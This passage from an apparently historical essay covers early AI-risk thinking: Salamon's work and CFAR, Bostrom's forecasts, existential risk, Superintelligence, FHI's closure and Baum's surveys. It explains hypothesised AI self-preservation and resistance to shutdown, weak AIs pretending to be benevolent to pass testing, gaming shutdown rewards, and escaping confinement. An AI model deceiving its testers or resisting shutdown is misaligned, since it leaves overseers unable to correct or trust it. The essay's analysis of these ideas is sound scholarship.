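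Salamon argued for the third claim by saying that almost any goal can be served better by rearranging matter, and that most rearrangements would kill us. She stressed how many kinds of mind are possible, and said that talking about AI as one thing was like talking about "animals that aren't starfishes". But engineers choose designs, train or test them, and discard many, rather than picking minds at random, so we can infer little from the range of possible minds about which ones people will build.

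Salamon gave no probabilities in the talk, although she had helped present the case for using them three months earlier. In the transcript, she first says that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "would kill us" and later that it "could kill us". The change may be a transcriber's mistake, but the two claims are very different, and a probability would have made clear which she meant.

Some of the audience were unimpressed by Salamon's speech. The New Atlantis called it a fairly standard "promise and peril" speech. Khan (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, found it unsurprising and "hurried at the end", when Salamon discussed what to do. She did little more there than name some useful subjects, such as moral psychology and theoretical computer science.

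### Is intelligence simple?

In her next paper, *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon and her coauthors Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) looked for evidence on whether an intelligence explosion would be sudden. They asked whether efficient general intelligence follows from a few simple principles, as much of physics does, or is a collection of special tricks. The AI pioneer John McCarthy believed in simple principles, and suggested that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects". Other researchers had compared the human mind to a Swiss army knife.

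If intelligence depends on simple principles, somebody might discover them without much warning, and a machine that could apply them might quickly design better machines. But people might also understand such a machine well enough to show that it was safe. If intelligence is a collection of separate tricks, progress should be gradual, but the resulting machines would be too complicated for anyone to prove much about them.

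Salamon and colleagues found evidence on both sides. Some learning programs short enough to fit in 100 lines of code would eventually predict any source of data at least as well as any other program could, but they need infinite computing power. Larger brains correlate with greater intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, which suggests that evolution could make an animal more intelligent by adding more of the same tissue. Complex learning also evolved separately in crows, parrots, elephants, primates, and octopuses and their relatives, so it may be fairly easy to evolve once an animal has a nervous system.

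On the other hand, mathematicians had proved that no learning method beats the others in every possible world, so human brains may succeed partly because they closely fit the world they evolved in. Some advances in AI research, such as Bayesian networks (a general way to reason with probabilities), were broad, while others, such as Google's method for ranking web pages, were closer to special tricks.

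The paper concluded only that the evidence "weakly" favoured simple principles and a relatively abrupt takeoff. That caution was justified, because the brain-size evidence supports gradual progress at least as well. If more of the same tissue makes an animal cleverer, more hardware might make an AI cleverer, and the paper had listed gradually adding hardware as an alternative to a conceptual breakthrough.

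Some things that should occur together, according to the paper, have not done so in the large neural networks of the 2020s. Developers train these networks with fairly simple, general methods, as one would expect if intelligence were intelligible. But much of the progress came from adding hardware and data, and nobody understands the networks well enough to prove that they are safe.

### *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*

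Muehlhauser and Salamon brought the institute's case together in 2012, in a chapter for an academic collection called *Singularity Hypotheses*. They argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that if it comes, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. They also argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits.

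Salamon wrote an earlier version of the chapter with Bostrom. *The Intelligence Explosion* (Salamon and Bostrom 2011), written for the same book, sketches the second and third claims. Most of the sketch resembles Salamon's 2009 talk, so she probably brought those arguments to the chapter, though in the talk she credited Rayhawk with the point that software can be copied. One passage on the history of economic growth reappears almost word for word in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which suggests that he wrote it. The sketch has only a sentence on when AI might arrive, so the chapter's longer discussion of dates came later. Muehlhauser probably contributed it, since he was writing about AI forecasts at the time, but nothing in the published texts proves this.

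To judge when AI might arrive, the chapter weighed factors that might speed it up, such as better hardware, more data and commercial rewards, against factors that might slow it down, such as the end of Moore's law or a collapse of society. Expert opinion was of little help. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* drew on a collection of 95 predictions compiled by two Singularity Institute researchers. It found that the experts' predictions contradicted each other and looked no different from those of non-experts, and that there was some truth in the joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. These findings are a strong objection to naming a specific year, but a much weaker one to the claim that AI has a substantial chance of arriving within a century, because people who cannot predict a date have little reason to rule out the next ninety years.

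Salamon and Bostrom gave four reasons for expecting rapid progress after human-level AI. Software can run faster on faster machines, it can be copied, programmers can edit it and test the results quickly, and an AI that is better than its makers at designing AI can improve itself.

Salamon and Bostrom's historical evidence was weaker. In early prehistory, they wrote, human production took about a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and today the world economy adds that much every ninety minutes. Part of the difference is due to size, since a large economy adds a fixed amount sooner than a small one growing at the same rate. They wrote that past accelerations do not show that AI will move faster than technology does now, only that today's pace is not guaranteed to continue.

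Anna Salamon, Rayhawk, Steven Kaas and Peter Salamon studied the economics of copying in *Economic Implications of Software Minds* (2010). An owner would keep buying computers for new copies until another copy earned less than its computing cost. In her 2009 talk, Anna Salamon contrasted an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run with one that runs on an ordinary computer. There could soon be billions of copies of the cheap one, but a thousand copies of the expensive one would cost a billion dollars a day, so its owners might have to wait years for cheaper hardware.

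A sudden change is therefore more likely if the software arrives last, after cheap hardware has piled up. Salamon and Bostrom wrote that most AI researchers expected software to be the bottleneck. In the worked example above, software also comes last, but by then the project can afford only ten times the hardware it needs. That would run ten artificial researchers, or one at ten times the speed, which would be useful but far from an explosion.

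Self-improvement is the weakest step in the chapter's argument, as it was in Good's, because nobody knew whether the gains would shrink from one design to the next. Salamon and Bostrom wrote that the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff "appears comparatively small". They did not say how they had measured the range, and a small range of scenarios can have a large share of the probability. Users of The Uncertain Future broke this kind of judgement into parts, but the tool's model stopped at the arrival of human-level AI. The institute had made explicit estimates of when AI might arrive, but continued to argue about what would happen next without such estimates.

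The 2011 sketch made a better case for the danger than the talk did, because it no longer depended only on the number of possible minds. Salamon and Bostrom argued that developers would give early AIs goals that were useful stand-ins for what the developers really wanted. They also argued that many AIs, despite having different goals, would pretend to be benevolent while they were weak, so testing might miss the bad ones. This answers the objection that engineers throw away designs that misbehave, provided that an AI understands its position well enough to pretend before it is strong enough to do serious harm. If it learns to deceive only later, or does it badly at first, its makers will have some warning.

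### From papers to workshops

Salamon also gave the last talk of the 2009 Summit, on how much people could gain by working out what matters to them. According to The New Atlantis, she argued that people tend to act from roles, not goals. For example, they spend years in medical school because they like the role of doctor, and never compare salaries. The magazine's writer asked why a role could not be a goal, and wondered whether she spoke at conferences to maximise her income. The objection to her example is fair, since someone who wants to be a doctor may not care much about pay. But people can also fail at aims they do hold, and Salamon made that case better in a 2010 LessWrong post, *Humans Are Not Automatically Strategic*. It listed steps people often skip, such as asking what they are trying to achieve and how they would know if they had achieved it.

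The institute's research was already partly a way to train people. McCabe, Nelson and János Kramár, who all wrote papers with Salamon, were visiting fellows there. In 2011 the institute held summer camps on rationality. The next year Salamon, Julia Galef, Andrew Critch and Michael Smith founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) as a separate organisation. They reasoned that psychologists had described many common thinking errors but had done little to train people out of them. If capable people learned to think more clearly, they might do more about the world's largest problems, of which Salamon considered AI the most important.

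CFAR's main product was a residential workshop of about four days, which cost around $3,900 in the mid-2010s, with discounts for some. Participants practised making "trigger-action plans", which tie an intended action to a specific cue, such as sitting down at a desk. Psychologists had found support for a similar method, called "implementation intentions". In another exercise, "double crux", two people who disagree look for a factual question that would change both their minds if they settled it. The Uncertain Future was an earlier attempt to do much the same for people who disagreed about AI.

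There is little evidence that the workshops worked. In 2015 CFAR published a study that compared participants' answers before a workshop with their answers about a year later. On average, they reported modest improvements in areas such as well-being. But the study had no control group, and if people tend to sign up when they are unusually dissatisfied, many would feel better a year later anyway. Greater well-being also doesn't show that participants reasoned better about AI.

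CFAR became more closely involved with AI safety over time. In 2015 it helped run a summer programme for potential researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. In December 2016 Salamon announced in a LessWrong post, *CFAR's New Focus, and AI Safety*, that the centre would concentrate on improving the thinking of people who might help with AI risk. CFAR and MIRI later held workshops on AI risk for programmers, from among whom MIRI hoped to hire.

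Some people had valued CFAR because it did not favour one cause, and Salamon discussed their concerns in a second post that month. They had reason to worry, because a teacher who wants students to reason well should welcome their good arguments against her own view, but if she is also recruiting them, such an argument can lose her a recruit. It is also hard to tell how many people CFAR brought into the field, because many of the participants it chose were already interested in AI risk and might have joined without it.

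Salamon later made a deeper criticism herself in *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), also on LessWrong. The post describes people who become disoriented when they start to take AI risk seriously. They may stop trusting common sense, or lose touch with ordinary plans and pleasures that had kept them steady. She thought CFAR had sometimes made this worse by treating people's resistance to new ideas as an obstacle, when it might have been protecting something they needed. This is a serious criticism of a school of reasoning, because techniques for dropping bad habits of thought can also lead people to drop useful ones.

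CFAR ran few public workshops in the following years. In September 2025 Salamon announced two pilot workshops, one in California that November and one near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. She also asked people to call the organisation "A Center for Applied Rationality" instead of "the" center, so that it would not look like the one official home of the subject.

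## Nick Bostrom and the move into academic philosophy

By the time Bostrom wrote about the intelligence explosion with Salamon, he had spent more than a decade turning ideas from the mailing lists into papers that philosophers could assess. His education had prepared him for this work. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), Bostrom's first degree, at Gothenburg, covered philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI, and he went on to study physics and computational neuroscience.

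### The World Transhumanist Association

As Bostrom tells it, he and Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998 to give all transhumanist groups a common organisation, whatever their politics. The Extropians, by contrast, were mostly libertarian. The association started with a short declaration of principles and a much longer list of frequently asked questions. Bostrom wrote the answers with help from Pearce, Max More, the disability rights activist Kathryn Aegis and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden. More than fifty people commented on drafts. Writing a consensus document required them to agree on a wording, whereas mailing list arguments could end unresolved.

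The association also started an online journal. In its first volume, Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, but it relied on volunteers and could not pay the salaries of the researchers it published.

### A forecast from hardware

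In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) set out the case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century. He estimated how many operations per second the brain performs and projected when computers would reach that speed.

Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying four numbers. The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, each with about 5 × 10<sup>3</sup> synapses (connections to other neurons). Each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, and each signal contains about 5 bits. The product is 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, which he wrote as 10<sup>17</sup>. He treated this as an upper estimate because much of the brain's activity seems to be redundant. His lower estimate, 10<sup>14</sup>, came from Moravec, who had compared the retina with robot vision programs that detect edges and scaled the result up to the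 whole brain.

The fastest computer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, and Bostrom assumed that speeds would double every 12 or 18 months. The rest is arithmetic:

| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Doublings needed | Date if speed doubles every 12 months | Date if every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled up from the retina | 10<sup>14</sup> | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 |
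| Every neuron simulated | 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 |

Bostrom gave the same dates, except for 2008 instead of 2007. The two estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 2,500, but this shifts the date by only 11 to 17 years, because steady doubling soon closes even a large gap. The hardware forecast also held up well. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower estimate in 2005, and Japan's Fugaku passed the upper one in 2020.

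Nobody had human-level AI in 2005, however. The calculation covers only the hardware needed to run a mind. For the software, Bostrom made what he called "a wild guess" of about fifteen years. He had some evidence that the brain might use only a few general learning rules. When experimenters routed visual signals to the area of a newborn ferret's brain that normally handles hearing, that area learned to process them. Bostrom was right to look for a general learning method, but he doubted that backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial neural networks, would work well beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers later used it to train the huge networks of the 2010s and 2020s.

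He also left out most of the computation needed for learning. A machine as fast as a brain might still need twenty years of experience to think like an adult. At his two estimates, one attempt would take between 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and researchers would probably have to try many designs.

The paper gave no probabilities. In a postscript of 2008, Bostrom explained that he had outlined "the case for" an early date without denying that there was a case against, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. A reader of the original could easily have thought he was more confident. (In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, a companion piece, he conceded that the time needed for software is harder to analyse rigorously.)

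Bostrom discussed control only briefly. He wrote that it was contentious whether programmers could guarantee a superintelligence would be harmless, and that people would probably build one even without a guarantee.

### Existential risk

Bostrom discussed the danger in a talk at a gathering of Drexler's Foresight Institute. In a note the institute posted as *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he offered an expanded version for comment and wondered whether it might become a white paper for the institute. He published the paper as *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) in the transhumanist association's journal while he was at Yale.

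Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by whether people can recover from them (endurable or terminal). Car theft is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal.

Because an existential risk can destroy humanity's potential without killing anyone, the definition depends on a view about what potential is worth having. Bostrom considered it an existential disaster if humanity survived but could never develop into something greater. Someone who is content with human life as it is could agree with him about extinction but disagree that this outcome is a disaster. The 2002 wording also refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth rather than to the human species, so it can include successors who are not human.

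Bostrom argued that ordinary ways of managing risk fail for human extinction, because people usually learn from accidents and no one would survive to learn from this one. Any country that reduces the risk also pays the whole cost and gets only a fraction of the benefit, most of which goes to people who are not yet born. This is a good argument for studying such risks in advance. He gave much less support for his estimate of the danger. He thought it would be misguided to put the total risk below 25%, but he offered this as a subjective opinion.

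The paper also introduced "differential technological development", the proposal that people should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. It was an alternative to both Joy's proposal to give up some research and Vinge's view that competition would defeat any attempt to stop.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom explained why a utilitarian should care more about reducing existential risk than about faster progress. If a future civilisation could use the resources of the universe for a billion years, a one-year delay would lose about a billionth of the possible value. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of that value, enough to offset ten million years of delay. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he claimed that even small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value under many theories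 of value, not just utilitarianism.

Reasoning of this kind can lead to absurd conclusions. A mugger without a weapon might promise an astronomical reward tomorrow in exchange for a wallet today. If the reward is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth makes it worth handing over the wallet. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" on *Overcoming Bias* in 2007, and Bostrom wrote it up for the philosophy journal *Analysis* two years later. It is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks existential risk is tiny and relies on the size of the future to make up for it. It is much less serious if the risk is anywhere near 25%, and in that case it does not refute the argument for reducing the risk.

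### The paperclip example

In the 2002 paper, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom (2003) gave a similar example about paperclips in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and its top goal becomes making paperclips. It converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into factories. It has no grudge against people, but they are made of useful material and might interfere. The example is much like Bostrom's 1998 example of park benches, but it illustrates how the mistake could happen.

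Bostrom recommended giving a superintelligence philanthropy as its top goal, since a machine that wanted to help people would not choose to stop wanting to. He also worried that a small group might build a superintelligence to serve only themselves.

In "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003), which contains the well-known example of a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips, Bostrom thought the total risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as they could, but with great care. He expected nanotechnology of the kind Drexler described to create terrible risks of its own, which a friendly superintelligence could help people survive. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive its risks as well as those of superintelligence. This argument depended heavily on Drexler being right about assemblers.

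### Two theses about intelligence and goals

The examples show that a machine might have an absurd goal. Bostrom stated the general claims behind them in *The Superintelligent Will*, published in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2012.

The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end.

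Philosophers who follow Kant would object that reason itself requires moral conduct, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would recognise that turning people into paperclips is wrong and would stop. Yudkowsky had hoped for something like this in the 1990s. Bostrom replied that his orthogonality thesis concerns intelligence in a narrow sense. If full rationality includes caring about morality, then a machine could be superb at planning without being fully rational, and it would be no less dangerous. It might even know the moral truth and not act on it. In 2013 his colleague Stuart Armstrong argued that anyone who rejects the thesis has to explain why engineers could never build an efficient machine with a given bad goal, even if they tried.

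This reply succeeds, but it rules out only the assumption that greater intelligence automatically makes a machine good. Like Salamon's point about the range of possible minds, it doesn't show how likely engineers are to build a bad one.

The instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because these would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom listed preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and a machine whose goal is to cure cancer would both have a reason to stay switched on. The thesis therefore offers a way to predict some of what a superior mind will do without knowing its final goal, which Vinge's essay did not.

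Omohundro had already made most of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that, unless its designers took special care, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, because it could not win games while off, and would try to acquire more computing power. He called such tendencies drives and expected them to appear in any sufficiently advanced system whose designers did not counteract them. Burden and colleagues describe Bostrom's thesis as an elaboration of Omohundro's, which is fair. Bostrom mainly made the claim more careful, noting, for example, that a machine might not resist being destroyed if a copy with the same goals survived.

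The main objection, much like the one Roko raised against Yudkowsky in 2008, is that a capable machine need not pursue one goal consistently over a long time. Drexler went further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers*. He thought companies could automate every task, including AI research, with many separate services, none of which needs goals of its own.

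The usual reply is that companies will build agents even if they do not have to, because customers will want machines that can carry out long projects without supervision. An agent need not be perfectly consistent to notice that it will fail if someone turns it off. The prediction about the market is reasonable, but it makes the danger depend on what companies choose to build. If they mostly sold narrow services that do short tasks, the thesis would apply to few of their products.

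Burden and colleagues summarise a result by Soares and others on why it is hard to make a machine accept shutdown by rewarding it for doing so. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a machine's plan is equally likely to score 10 or 0, for an average of 5. If shutdown scores 1, the machine will resist it. If shutdown scores 8, the machine will provoke its operators into shutting it down at once. If shutdown scores 5, the machine seems indifferent, but it has a reason to gamble by starting the plan and provoking a shutdown only if things go badly. This strategy averages 7.5, because it scores 10 half the time and 5 the other half.

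### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom wrote the 2012 paper at his own institute. James Martin, a computing entrepreneur and futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at first for three years. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, lists the later money as well:

| Period | Source | Amount |
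|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Martin's school at Oxford | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | The same school's programme on future technology | £1.2 million |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £0.76 million |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk | $1.8 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

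The European Research Council added €2 million for work on decisions under uncertainty. In its early years, FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and had to take the grants it could get. The European Union paid for research on human enhancement, and Amlin paid for research on whether insurers who share flawed models might fail together. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI members produced 40 journal papers and five books, some of them mainly to satisfy funders.

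FHI did not require its researchers to teach. Most had contracts of two or three years, and FHI offered extensions to only about 30% of them. Early recruits included Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord, who later co-founded effective altruism. Drexler joined in 2011. FHI also helped start *Overcoming Bias*, the blog on which Yudkowsky wrote his essays.

Some of the institute's best work was about method, and is useful whatever one thinks about superintelligence. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg examined how far to trust calculations that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Suppose physicists put the chance that a particle accelerator will destroy the Earth at one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake. The chance of a mistake is then a million times larger than the reported risk, so the main worry should be that the calculation is wrong. Milan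 Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom described a bias in the historical record that they called the "anthropic shadow". Nobody would be here to study the past if a recent catastrophe had prevented humans from evolving, so the lack of such catastrophes is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

FHI also helped Yudkowsky get published. He spoke at its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter he wrote with Bostrom for a Cambridge handbook, discussed the moral status of machines as well as their safety. FHI held its first conference specifically on AI in January 2011 and hired Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical safety. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe started an AI governance programme there, which became FHI's largest team. FHI had about 40 staff just before the pandemic.

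### What *Superintelligence* added

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks in general. The chapter on AI kept growing until it replaced the rest, and it came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. Much of the material was familiar to people who had followed the earlier discussions:

| Argument in the book | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Good, 1959 and 1965 |
| A confined machine talks its way out | Good, 1970; Vinge, 1993; Yudkowsky's games from 2002 |
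| Machines with different goals seek similar means | Omohundro, 2008 |
| An AI should act on what people would want if they knew more | Yudkowsky, 2004 |
| A weak AI pretends to be benevolent | Salamon and Bostrom, 2011 |

Bostrom's additions included a simple equation for the speed of a takeoff, in which the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of making further progress (which he called recalcitrance). Suppose the machine does all the research, so that effort equals its intelligence, and intelligence and difficulty both start at 1, with time measured in years. If the difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially and reaches about 2.7 after one year. If the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence reaches only 2. If the difficulty falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, intelligence becomes infinite after one year.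 The equation summarizes the old disagreement between Yudkowsky and his critics, but people still have to find out how the difficulty changes. Bostrom thought a fast takeoff was more likely than a slow one, but the equation itself doesn't support that view.

Bostrom then argued that if one project got far enough ahead, it might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world, and form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. Hanson had thought this outcome unlikely in his debate with Yudkowsky.

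In the book, Bostrom also divided the ways to control a superintelligence into two groups. Designers can limit what it is able to do, for example by confining it or setting tripwires that shut it down, or they can try to shape its goals. Bostrom went through the weaknesses of each method. He also added to the earlier point about machines that pretend to be benevolent by explaining why people might trust them. As AI improves, better systems might have fewer accidents, and people would reasonably conclude that smarter machines are safer.

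Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for a failure in which a machine achieves its goal in a way its designers never intended. Asking for exactly one million paperclips would not prevent this, because the machine can never be completely certain that it counted correctly and might turn the planet into equipment for recounting them. Many readers object that a machine this clever would understand what its makers meant. Bostrom answered that it might understand and not care, because its goal is what they wrote down. His answer is sound for a machine with a fixed, written goal, but developers do not write down the goals of today's large language models in this way. For these systems, the question is whether training gives them the goal of doing what people mean.

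Seth Baum told Ough that AI seemed to be heading towards many systems rather than one that breaks out and takes over, which would make the paperclip example outdated. He thought it "a little harsh" to call this a mistake, since Bostrom wrote when there was little AI to observe, and he acknowledged that the technology might change direction again. *Superintelligence* became a bestseller and introduced these arguments to people who didn't read mailing lists.

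### Why the institute closed

In 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money, which left much of the 2018 grant unspent. The governance team left the university in 2021. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Oxford explained very little in its public statement. It said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close the institute. Bostrom told Ough that the university had given him a more specific reason, that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI.

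FHI's staff mostly blamed the faculty. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy and reports that one small grant took 308 e-mails to arrive after everyone had approved it. During the pandemic, Jan Kulveit was offered funding to expand a forecasting project, but the university could not easily accept the money and the expansion never happened.

Former colleagues also criticised FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed it, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom as a thinker but said that Bostrom delegated badly and neglected relations with the university. Bostrom considered the letter well-meant but thought it set the institute back by about a year. Sandberg concedes that FHI did not invest enough in university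 politics.

Two scandals made matters worse. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire whose money had excited many people around FHI, lost his business to a fraud scandal in late 2022. In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a 1996 message to the Extropians' list, in which he had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. He had learned that a critic had found the message and was likely to publish it. The university suspended him, then concluded that August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom said the university told him, when he asked, that the message had not influenced FHI's closure.

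The freeze came at least two years before either scandal, which supports an administrative explanation for how the trouble began, but the scandals could still have made a rescue harder. The faculty was not simply hostile to the subject, since the Global Priorities Institute, which worked on related questions at Oxford, outlived FHI. Dividing the blame is harder because the university has said so little and nearly all the detailed accounts come from people who liked the institute. Sandberg says his account is not unbiased, and Bostrom hosts Ough's chapter on his own website.

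People also disagree about what was lost. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that much of its research was of low quality. She also thought it was a mistake to divide existential risk into separate topics such as AI and disease, because the same institutions help produce many of the dangers. Her criticism applies more to FHI's choice of subjects than to its papers on method.

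### Bostrom's views since 2024

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* came out shortly before the closure. In it, he supposes that superintelligence has gone well and asks what people would do with their lives when machines can do everything better, including things people now do outside their jobs, such as raising children. Some readers thought the book showed he had become more optimistic. He told Ough in 2024 that there had been "no fundamental shift" in his thinking, and that he had written about the dangers first because they were more urgent. He also said he had had enough of academia. He now preferred shorter projects to books, which take years, because he thought powerful AI might arrive soon.

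In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom suggested that the companies building the most advanced AI should sell shares to investors worldwide, under safety rules set by governments. He compared this model with a secret state project and an international laboratory, and thought it more practical than either if time is short. It would spread ownership beyond one country, but people without money to invest would get no shares.

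*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) looks at first like a reversal of *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom asked what would be best for people who are already alive, many of whom will die of age or disease if superintelligence does not arrive in time to help them. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so on a very rough version of the argument, a year's delay is worthwhile for them only if it cuts the chance that AI kills everyone by about 0.75 percentage points. *Astronomical Waste* had argued in 2003 that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years.

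Almost all of the difference comes from leaving out future generations. Bostrom was developing an exception he had noted in 2003, that people who care mainly about those now living would have more reason to hurry. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best course was to move quickly towards very capable AI and then pause briefly before putting it fully to use. This conclusion also assumes that superintelligence could greatly extend people's lives and that developers would learn something useful during the pause.

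## Seth Baum, risk analysis and surveys of experts

In 2002, Bostrom put the total existential risk at 25% or more and called this a subjective opinion. People who assess nuclear reactors or forecast the climate also rely on opinion where they lack data, but they have procedures for collecting opinions and for showing how a final number depends on its parts. Seth Baum brought two of these procedures, expert elicitation and the fault tree, to the discussion of AI. Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities or dates, and a fault tree is a diagram of what has to go wrong for a disaster to happen.

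Baum trained in optics, applied mathematics, electrical engineering and geography, rather than in philosophy or programming (Baum, 2025, *Curriculum Vitae*). His dissertation, for a doctorate in geography from Pennsylvania State University, was about how to weigh the effects of climate change on people in distant places and times.

### The survey at AGI-09

In March 2009 Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person. Ben Goertzel was leading the OpenCog project, and his father Ted was a sociologist. Baum writes in *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page* that they modeled their questionnaire mainly on a 2006 study by Granger Morgan and others, who had asked climate scientists how strongly airborne particles affect the climate.

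Eleven of the 21 respondents came from universities, and six of those were doctoral students. Most of the others led research at small AI organisations or worked for technology companies, and one was a patent attorney. The survey asked when AI would reach four milestones: solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, passing the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass for a person), doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and becoming superhuman. For each milestone, respondents gave a best guess and the dates by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident that AI would reach it.

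AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the median dates for a machine passing the Turing test as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Individual answers varied widely. A blog post also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010) counted fifteen people who expected a machine to pass the test by the 2040s, but others answered "never" to some questions, especially the one about superhuman AI.

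The experts agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones, but disagreed about the order of the rest. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that one expert thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine has to hide its superior abilities to pass for human. Another warned that advances in language processing might let a program pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a child. That was a good warning, because language models have since passed much harder exams and people still argue about what their scores mean.

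The experts were less accurate about the effect of funding. When asked to imagine $100 billion a year for AGI research, they moved their predicted dates by only a few years, and several thought so much money would slow the field down. (Because of a typing error, some of the questions said $1 billion.) Goertzel and colleagues argued that these doubts were probably sincere, since the respondents would have benefited from the money. They probably were, but sincere doubts can still be wrong, and much of the later progress came from very expensive hardware and data.

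The experts disagreed even more about the danger. The survey asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four experts put it above 60% in all three cases. Only four experts gave the same estimate for all three developers, so most experts thought it mattered who built the AI.

The sample is the survey's main weakness. AI Impacts, a research group that later ran much larger surveys, notes that people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon AGI will arrive. A poll at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research suggests how large the difference can be. In that poll, 41% of respondents said it would take more than 50 years for computers to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never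 happen. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their results broadly agreed with this poll, which is hard to accept when 82% of its respondents gave one of those two answers.

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) concluded in *How long until human-level AI?* that people should seriously consider the possibility of human-level AI in the near term. Their survey gives this modest conclusion some support, because it shows that people who worked on the problem did not think the idea was absurd, but it does not provide a good estimate of the date.

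### The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

Baum and Tony Barrett, another risk analyst, founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in 2011. GCRI's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the institute's approach as applying insights from the study of other risks, such as climate change and nuclear weapons, to AI. In 2013 Baum, Barrett and an assistant published a model of how a false alarm might start a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Baum has also written about asteroids, about feeding people after a global disaster and, with Steven Umbrello, about the kind of nanotechnology that Drexler proposed.

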